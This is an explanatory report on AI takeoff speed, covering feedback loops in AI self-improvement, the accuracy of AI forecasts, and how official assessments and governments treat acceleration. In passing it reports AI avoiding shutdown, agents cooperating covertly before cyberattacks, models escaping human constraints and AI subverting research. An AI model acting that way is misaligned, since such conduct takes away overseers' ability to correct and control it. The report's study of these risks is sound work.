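Some evidence suggests that AI is acquiring research judgment. Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models released in 2025 beat the researchers 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. They also cite Si and colleagues, who found that people rated AI's research ideas highly compared with those of human researchers.

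Trehan and Chopra, however, had AI attempt research by itself and found weaknesses in both its taste and its execution. Recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but the models solve few complex debugging problems. An AI that does well on individual decisions may still be unable to pick a research direction that produces useful results a year later, and an idea that is rated highly may not work.

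In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that automating AI research would quickly produce superintelligence, even if AI became very good at that research. He argues that nobody can become good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that only slow contact with the real world provides the full range of problems. Cunningham and colleagues consider a milder version, in which AI improves explosively at coding, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers while its broader abilities improve much more slowly. They add that this might change suddenly if a narrow system discovered a way for AI to learn new tasks from very few examples.

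A convincing test would let AI systems and human researchers choose their own projects, give them equal budgets, and compare what they discovered after several months. Companies could also report what share of their technical advances came from AI.

### How long does one round of improvement take?

Ord calls the time that one pass through the feedback loop takes the "generation time". It is seconds when AI rewrites the software tools around a model, months for better pretraining, and decades for a successor to today's chipmaking machines. The quickest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI capable, so he expects them to run out of gains early.

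Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described in 1985 how shrinking generation times could produce an explosion. Suppose AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, they then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. After four years, the computers would be infinitely fast.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time would probably stop this well before then, but takeoff could still be fast. Suppose each round doubles AI's ability, the first takes six months, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, ability would become infinite after five years. If no round can take less than a month, rounds shrink to that length after a little over four years. Ability then doubles every month, about a 4,000-fold increase each year.

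This resembles a path that Ord finds quite plausible, in which progress speeds up as machines replace people in AI research, continues for a while at a very fast but steady rate, and finally levels off. He adds that AI research would be dangerously fast even if the speed-up stopped at ten times, because each year would bring a decade of progress.

The time needed to train each new model may be the easiest crux to measure. Ord suggests requiring companies to report how long pretraining and later reinforcement learning take for each new model. Governments could also set a minimum time, and a waiting period like the one Anthropic adopted in November has this effect.

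### How fast would better AI change the physical world?

The sharpest disagreement may be about what happens outside computers. Cotra describes a fast-takeoff view in which AI that had rapidly improved itself would take only months, or even days, to create technologies that would have taken people centuries.

People who hold the slow view also expect AI to improve itself at an increasing rate, but only after machines take over the physical work behind it, such as making chips. They therefore expect physical industry to change visibly before AI fully automates science. People who hold the fast view expect little visible change before then, so the lack of such changes today is poor evidence against a fast takeoff.

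*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for rapid change by comparing growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total intellectual work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does about as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore start to grow far faster than it ever has.

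More research effort doesn't make a physical experiment finish sooner. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulated AI systems that tested ideas one at a time. More intelligent systems chose better ideas, but every test took a fixed time. When each test took 100 times as long, even a system that always chose the best available idea needed about 95 times as long to finish. This result follows largely from the fixed test time, so it illustrates the argument without proving it. In practice, AI might run many experiments at once or replace some with simulations, though long medical trials would be harder to shorten.

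People can also slow a takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

Cotra's measure would settle the question after the fact. If batteries, materials and robots made ten years of ordinary progress in one calendar year, the sceptics would be wrong. Until then, the best evidence might be how much AI shortens the total time needed to develop, test and manufacture individual physical products.

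### Which past events are the best guide?

Because the measurements are so uncertain, forecasters' estimates of takeoff speed depend heavily on which past events they think AI will resemble. That choice also affects which side has the burden of proof.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology". According to a summary in *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement*, they expect it to transform the world about as quickly as electricity or the internet did, even if AI helps improve itself. They think people will adopt it slowly and progress will run into physical barriers. They also reject the idea that AI will overtake people on a single scale of intelligence, since people can use AI to become more capable themselves. On this view, anyone who predicts a takeoff has to show why AI would break the historical pattern. The obvious reply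 is that AI might do research itself, whereas electricity and the internet only helped people do it.

*AI 2027* relies more on the recent history of AI, especially the growing length of the tasks it can complete. On this approach, people who expect these trends to stop have to explain why. Extending the trends has often predicted progress better than cautious experts have. But the trends cover only a few years, and most of the data come from a time when people still did nearly all AI research, so they are little help in predicting what happens once AI does that research instead.

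A fast takeoff might not need a strong feedback loop. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, the *AI 2027* scenario involves millions of person-years of research on the way to superintelligence. The essay predicts that a kind of AI nobody has discovered yet could reach superintelligence with very little research, so takeoff would be extremely sharp even without self-improvement. If that is right, measurements of today's AI companies are almost useless for predicting takeoff speed. The prediction is also very hard to test before someone discovers the new kind of AI.

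Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who predicted the rapid growth of solar power, starts from the history of research, in which keeping up the same pace takes more and more resources. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But he wants evidence that this feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself, and he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so.

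This is much more pessimistic than the 9% figure implies. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive, and research effort grew by the same factor, the loop would be too weak by a factor of less than two. It would be 5 to 10 times too weak only if research effort had grown about 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the same 16 points. Naam and people who expect a fast takeoff therefore disagree partly about how far to trust what AI companies' staff say about their own productivity.

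Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no signs of accelerating. Six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That weakens this part of his case, but he could still be right that the loop can't sustain itself. He acknowledged that he might be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* looks at earlier feedback loops. Better chips run the software that engineers use to design better chips, yet chips haven't improved at an uncontrolled rate. Smartphone sales grew explosively until the market was full. These examples show that feedback loops eventually reach a limit, but they don't show how soon. An invasive species, another of the essay's examples, may stop spreading only after it has covered all the available territory. AI could likewise reach its limit before it matches the best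 human researchers, or long after it has surpassed them.

### Can discussion close the gap?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to see whether discussion would change their minds. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

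The study was about risk, not takeoff speed. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The discussion accounted for only part of the small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

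The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal version, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025. One of the best cruxes due to be settled by 2030 was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI could operate by itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Another useful question was whether participants' peers would change their minds by 2030, perhaps because people suspect there is new evidence when someone they trust changes their mind.

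The larger disagreements were about the long term, including how long AI would take to far surpass people in every field, whether it would develop dangerous goals, and how well society would respond. Sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. Worried participants more often started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

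The groups' forecasts were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. The median sceptic gave these a 30% chance and the median worried participant 40%. This suggests that the groups disagreed partly about how soon AI would become powerful enough to do great harm, though the wider definition of harm must also explain some of the change.

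## How accurate have these forecasters been so far?

Most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve, superforecasters usually by more than AI experts. Some well-known forecasts, including much of *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. Nobody can check a takeoff forecast yet, because AGI hasn't arrived. The AI forecasts that can be checked so far are mostly about test scores and company revenue. They are evidence about how fast AI is improving, but only weak evidence about whether AI will speed up its own development or transform society.

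### The 2022 tournament, three years later

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. But the experts did better on the AI questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

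| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In each row, the experts' probability is two to four times the superforecasters', though the results surprised the experts too. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But advances in the same kind of language model produced all four, so the evidence is much weaker than that, perhaps little stronger than a single result.

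Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts in both AI and climate expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may therefore have done better partly because they were generally optimistic about their own field.

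Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. These rules would be bad at predicting an intelligence explosion, which is a break from the trend. They can be more accurate than forecasters right up until such a break, so their success so far is poor evidence that one won't happen.

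The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants had no shared view of the danger from AI. The institute had hoped that accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but it did not. With only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, a weak relationship between accuracy and risk estimates would have been hard to detect.

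An earlier experiment on AI produced a similar pattern. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated the scores the most, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

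### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey tested a group with very different expectations. From December 2024, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
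|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
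| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, though the FrontierMath result was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low and later ones were about 10% too high, so the combined median was almost exactly right.

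The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The starting figure was out of date, and $6.4 billion would have been more accurate. That doesn't fully explain the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it.

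AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that people who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted benchmarks just as well as people who expected it sooner. The forecasters were about right on benchmarks overall, but this is therefore weak evidence for 2030, their median date for human-level AI. The survey notes that a naive reading of their accuracy would put the world on track for that date.

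AI Digest's next survey closed in January 2026 and covers the whole of that year, so its results aren't in yet.

### Forecasts overtaken in 2026

Some newer forecasts were proved wrong much sooner. Soon after the Forecasting Research Institute's December 2025 survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel closed, GPT-5.2 reached the score on the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) that the median expert had expected for 2030. The panel's forecast for 2026 was clearly too low, but the result is only a rough measure of GPT-5.2's ability. The model solved five of 15 problems, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

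Ajeya Cotra's forecasts ranked third in the AI Digest survey. When she reviewed them in January 2026, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue. She then predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, she considered that prediction much too low.

In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a post on her blog, Cotra traced the mistake to her choice of trend. The longest such time horizon was about five hours when she made her forecast. It had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, but every three and a half months during 2025. Over a year, the two trends give

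$$5 \times 2^{12/7} \approx 16 \quad \text{and} \quad 5 \times 2^{12/3.5} \approx 54$$

hours. Her 24 hours was much closer to the slower trend. In February, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. In March it corrected this to about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That measurement alone couldn't show that she was wrong. She also relied on other evidence, such as AI agents writing a web browser, and raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

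In August she scored ten less formal predictions for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had solved the hardest problem at that year's mathematical olympiad and finished a Pokémon game, but she knew of no AI that had organised a wedding. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. She didn't think this should automatically raise her probability of an intelligence explosion, partly because she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which are easier for AI.

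### Which groups came closest?

The broadest comparison is Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which covers 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were too optimistic, but Todd thinks only slightly, because what they predicted within six months tended to happen within six to 18. That assessment is generous, since 18 months is three times as long as they predicted.

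The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

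Like Cotra, Todd had hesitated between the slower long-run trend and the faster recent one, and his forecasts often fell halfway between them. He also underestimated how soon good scores would follow low ones. If a score doubles at a steady pace, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterward.

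Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", because methods that work in other fields have underestimated it every year. But these misses aren't independent. Someone who chose the slower trend in 2025 would have underestimated coding, mathematics and revenue all at once.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in February 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that its measurable parts were happening at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than they had predicted, but its valuation fell behind their prediction.

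The overall figure depends on the method. Averaging the individual predictions without first grouping them into categories gave 75%. By summer, the project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%. Part of that increase may be because the team dropped older predictions from the count, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025.

The scenario was least accurate on public opinion. Answers to a survey question about how much people worry about AI had not moved towards the predicted level, though the team thought it might have picked a poor measure. The team also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario had expected by mid-2026.

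Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 review of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, conducted before the recent boom, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Their tendency to underestimate AI may therefore be specific to the last few years rather than a lasting bias that one can simply correct for.

### Who decides which forecasts to score?

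The same group can look accurate or inaccurate depending on which predictions a reviewer chooses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true. The other four all predicted faster progress than occurred, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd looked at much the same period and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic.

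Both can be right. Bold predictions attract attention partly because they are extreme, so a list of the most prominent ones will contain many failures. The ledger also marks each prediction as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never does. Todd was interested in how late the predictions were. He had also argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and several of the forecasts he scored were his own, though he was open about his mistakes.

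A review that scores only the milestones AI has already reached will tend to find that forecasters were too slow, even if they were perfectly calibrated. Suppose such forecasters give each of ten milestones a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by 2035. By the end of 2026, about two will have arrived, years ahead of the median forecast. Nobody can yet tell which of the other eight will be late, so the review would count only the early arrivals.

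This may exaggerate the importance of the forecast for 2054, though that alone would not easily explain a miss of 28 years. The AI Digest survey largely avoids the problem because nearly all its questions resolved on the same date, whatever happened. Forecasters also predicted benchmark results more accurately in this survey than in the other reviews.

### From test scores to takeoff

Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance. She thinks that if one is coming, forecasters have a 75% chance of underestimating AI in the years before it, and otherwise a 50% chance. After learning that they did underestimate it, she should raise her probability to

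$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.75}{0.20 \times 0.75 + 0.80 \times 0.50} \approx 0.27$$

or 27%. The change is small because forecasters can underestimate AI for reasons that have nothing to do with a feedback loop, such as a rapid rise in spending on computing power.

The pattern of errors over time is more informative. If AI progress is fast but steady, a forecaster who switches to the newest trend should stop underestimating it. In an intelligence explosion, even the newest trend would soon be too slow, so she would keep underestimating progress. Todd's better results after 2025 fit steady progress. METR's finding in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed fits acceleration, but it covers only one company and about a year.

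Progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted, but this is equally weak evidence against a fast takeoff. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if everything continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, its one-year takeoff would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that the same ratio will apply after AI takes over the research. In the summer grading, the speed-up from AI lagged furthest behind the scenario's technical predictions. Three months later, METR's assessment led the project to estimate a speed-up that was very unlikely even under its most aggressive forecast.

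Forecasts of social change have been more accurate. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Superforecasters' poor record at predicting AI benchmark results therefore doesn't discredit their doubts about how much AI will change society. The small effects so far don't prove those doubts right either, because the dispute is about AI much more capable than today's. AI revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected, but the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July 2026 is only about a third of one percent of US output.

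Forecasts of how much AI speeds up AI research would be the most useful to score, but people first have to agree on how large the speedup has been. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in April. A forecast of a doubling would have been far too high by the first measure and far too low by the second.

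## How do governments and international scientific assessments treat takeoff speed?

The main international assessments accept that AI could speed up its own development, but they give no probability of their own for a fast takeoff. The most detailed one, the *International AI Safety Report*, treats everything from a plateau to dramatic acceleration by 2030 as plausible. It relies on published evidence, which is often months behind what AI companies can see. The bluntest warning in an official outlet came in November 2026, when a Chinese Communist Party journal wrote that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. No law appears to require a company to tell a government that AI is accelerating its research.

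### The International AI Safety Report

Governments started the International AI Safety Report series after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the UK AI Security Institute helps run its secretariat. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers, but its writers control the content and don't speak for any government.

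The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), written on behalf of 96 experts, stated that AI could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" in the coming months and years. Expert opinion and the available evidence supported all three possibilities. Developers were already using AI to write training software, design chips and select data, but researchers had hardly studied how this affected the pace of progress. The best evidence was an experiment in which AI agents beat expert engineers at AI research tasks when both had two hours, but lost when both had eight.

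The first edition was partly out of date before it appeared, because OpenAI announced its o3 model after the team stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Bengio wrote in an added note that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate", and that o3 had made a breakthrough on a reasoning test he had until recently thought out of reach.

In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) began publishing shorter updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* because the field was moving too quickly for a yearly report. They said little about the use of AI systems in AI research specifically. Across science, they judged these systems to be useful research assistants "but not yet autonomous scientists". One system that tried to do research alone had produced shallow literature reviews and many failed experiments.

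The next full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), gave acceleration much more space. It said progress by 2030 could plausibly plateau, continue at its current rate or "accelerate dramatically", for example because AI speeds up AI research. If each advance also makes the next one easier, decades of progress could happen in years. But the report found "little expert consensus" on which path was most likely, and very little data on how the feedback loop works in practice.

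The range of outcomes had therefore barely changed in a year, but the 2026 edition did include figures from METR's pilot survey, in which the median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. It then says that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% if AI could outperform researchers on month-long projects. The 18% figure applies only to the superforecasters, so readers could easily miss how close the two groups' conditional forecasts were. The passage also doesn't mention how few people took part.

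### The OECD's four scenarios

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, developed four scenarios for 2030 that appear in Bengio's 2026 edition:

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant and corrects some of its own mistakes | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
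| Progress continues | Completes many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals by itself | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

The fastest of the OECD's scenarios ends in 2030 with roughly human-level AI, which is where takeoff begins. The scenarios therefore do not cover how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence.

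The third scenario is also more relevant to takeoff than its name suggests. In it, AI can complete month-long professional tasks, which is close to the condition under which METR's superforecasters more than doubled their probability of a threefold acceleration. Progress could continue steadily for a few years and then accelerate because of AI's new capabilities.

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible and gives no probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, defends this way of planning. It points out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is.

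But officials also have to decide how much to spend. Suppose a government could pay $1 billion for preparations that would prevent $20 billion of damage if AI progress accelerated. The preparations are worth the money if the chance of acceleration is above

$$\frac{1}{20} = 5\%$$

Calling a scenario "plausible" isn't enough to show whether the spending is justified, because the scenario might have a probability of 1% or 40%. Both medians from METR's pilot, 8% and 20%, would justify it. Officials can therefore sometimes use a range of forecasts even when experts can't agree on a single number.

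### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from countries including the United States, China and Russia, and serve in a personal capacity. The first report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published in July, describes recent progress as rapid "and in some areas accelerating". It also lists AI development among the uses that AI's new abilities have made possible.

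The panel also cites research showing that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Bengio's 2026 edition, published five months earlier, gave only the seven-month figure. Official reports had therefore begun to reflect the faster trend, which Cotra had underweighted in her forecasts.

The panel's job is to document scientific agreement and disagreement without recommending policies. Members affirm broad agreement with the report but don't have to endorse every point. This lets 40 people with very different views publish a joint report, but it favours statements that few of them object to. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 1% chance and someone who gives it 40% can both accept that progress is accelerating in some areas.

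The panel is also not fully independent of the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio co-chairs the panel, and at least four other members have worked on the report as writers or advisers. When the two agree, it is partly because some of the same people helped produce both.

### What have national governments said?

US officials can examine some models before the public can use them. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave only "trusted partners" access to GPT-5.6 because the government wanted time to assess its capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities.

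The White House has since announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but decided not to publish it, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders can't check whether the framework covers how much a model speeds up AI research, so the lack of a public US position on takeoff speed is weak evidence of what officials believe.

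The UK and the EU have mostly contributed through the international assessments. The UK's AI minister and his Indian counterpart wrote forewords to the 2026 edition of Bengio's report. The British foreword mentions the pace of progress, but neither minister raises the possibility of AI accelerating AI research.

*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

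The journal's standing makes the essay good evidence that the idea is acceptable at a high level of the party. It is much weaker evidence that Chinese leaders expect an intelligence explosion soon, because people can warn about an event without predicting it. The essay was also about global governance, where China has its own diplomatic aims.

### Is the caution justified?

The best argument for caution is that the evidence is thin. METR's pilot was tiny, and the larger surveys found wide disagreement. If an official panel announced that a fast takeoff had a 15% chance, governments might treat that rough guess as an established result. Bengio also warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. A panel that raised a false alarm would probably find it harder to persuade governments next time.

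The main argument against relying on official reports is that they can't keep up with AI progress. The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026 and uses evidence published before December 2025. If readers rely on it for a year, its newest evidence will then be 14 months old. In a takeoff that made AI progress ten times as fast, those 14 months would bring almost 12 years of progress at the old rate.

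One projection became outdated within months, even without a takeoff. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reported in February that AI could complete half-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and projected that it might manage tasks of several hours by 2027. In May, METR put the figure at just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. If task length doubled every seven months, that increase would take about a year and a half.

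Relying on published evidence is also a problem because the best information about acceleration is inside the companies. For instance, most of what METR found informative at Anthropic remains secret, so a scientific panel can't cite it. The UN panel and Bengio both recognise this difficulty and call it the "evidence dilemma", meaning that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

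*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation GovAI, argues that heads of government need to prepare now. GovAI calls the evidence for an explosion preliminary, so it disagrees with the official assessments less about the facts than about how much evidence governments should need before acting.

Official panels could be more informative without hiding their disagreements. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, drew on an expert workshop about how far the automation of AI research could go. It described where the experts agreed, which assumptions divided them and what new evidence would help. Official panels could do the same and also publish each member's probability estimate anonymously. Their reports would still take time to appear, since CSET held its workshop in July 2025 and published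 the report about six months later.

### Does any law apply?

Some rules address takeoff speed indirectly. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when assessing risks. A California law from the same year requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Neither sets a rate of progress that a company must report.

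In November, Anthropic said in a filing for a planned share sale that it might soon meet its own threshold for accelerated progress. Securities law exists to protect investors, so a company that isn't selling shares to the public might never have to make such a statement.

Rules that depend on the computing power used to train a model could also miss an acceleration that comes from better algorithms. Bengio's 2026 edition warns that if algorithms improve at the top of the estimated range, sixfold a year, models might need 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030 for the same ability. This seems too low. Four years at that rate would give

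$$6^4 \approx 1{,}300$$

while 10 to 100 times corresponds to improvements of only about two- or threefold a year. A fixed limit could therefore become obsolete much sooner than the warning suggests, even before AI research accelerates.

### What could governments track?

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators. These are some of the most relevant to takeoff:

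| Indicator | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | How much research AI might be able to do | Real projects are longer and less clearly defined |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How fast algorithms are improving | Companies may tune their models to the tests |
| How a company divides its computing power | Whether AI is doing more of the internal work | Companies need a consistent way to classify its use |
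| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing researchers | The share also rises if experiments get bigger |
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks people have handed over to AI | Tracking employees raises privacy concerns |

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies confidentially report four indicators to governments: the division of computing power, computing's share of spending, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI tries to subvert research. These would show how much work AI was doing and how well people were supervising it. Chan and colleagues classify none of them as a measure of the speed of AI progress, so a government could receive all four and still not know whether progress had doubled in speed.

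The computing power needed to reach a fixed score measures speed more directly, but current estimates are too rough. Bengio's 2026 edition says that studies can't rule out yearly improvements anywhere from twofold to sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, the top of that range is

$$\frac{\log 6}{\log 2} \approx 2.6$$

times as fast as the bottom, so a real doubling in speed could be hidden by the uncertainty. Applying the same method to the same tests every few months would help, because a consistent error in the estimates matters less when one is looking for a change.

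The RAND paper also recommends that governments agree in advance on what would make them reconsider their plans. One proposed trigger is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If that share kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would pass 50% in January 2027.

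This is a crude projection, and "high-level supervision" may not match what RAND means by automation. But the UN panel's next annual report is meant to inform a meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The panel can publish shorter briefs before then, though it would need companies to keep releasing their figures.
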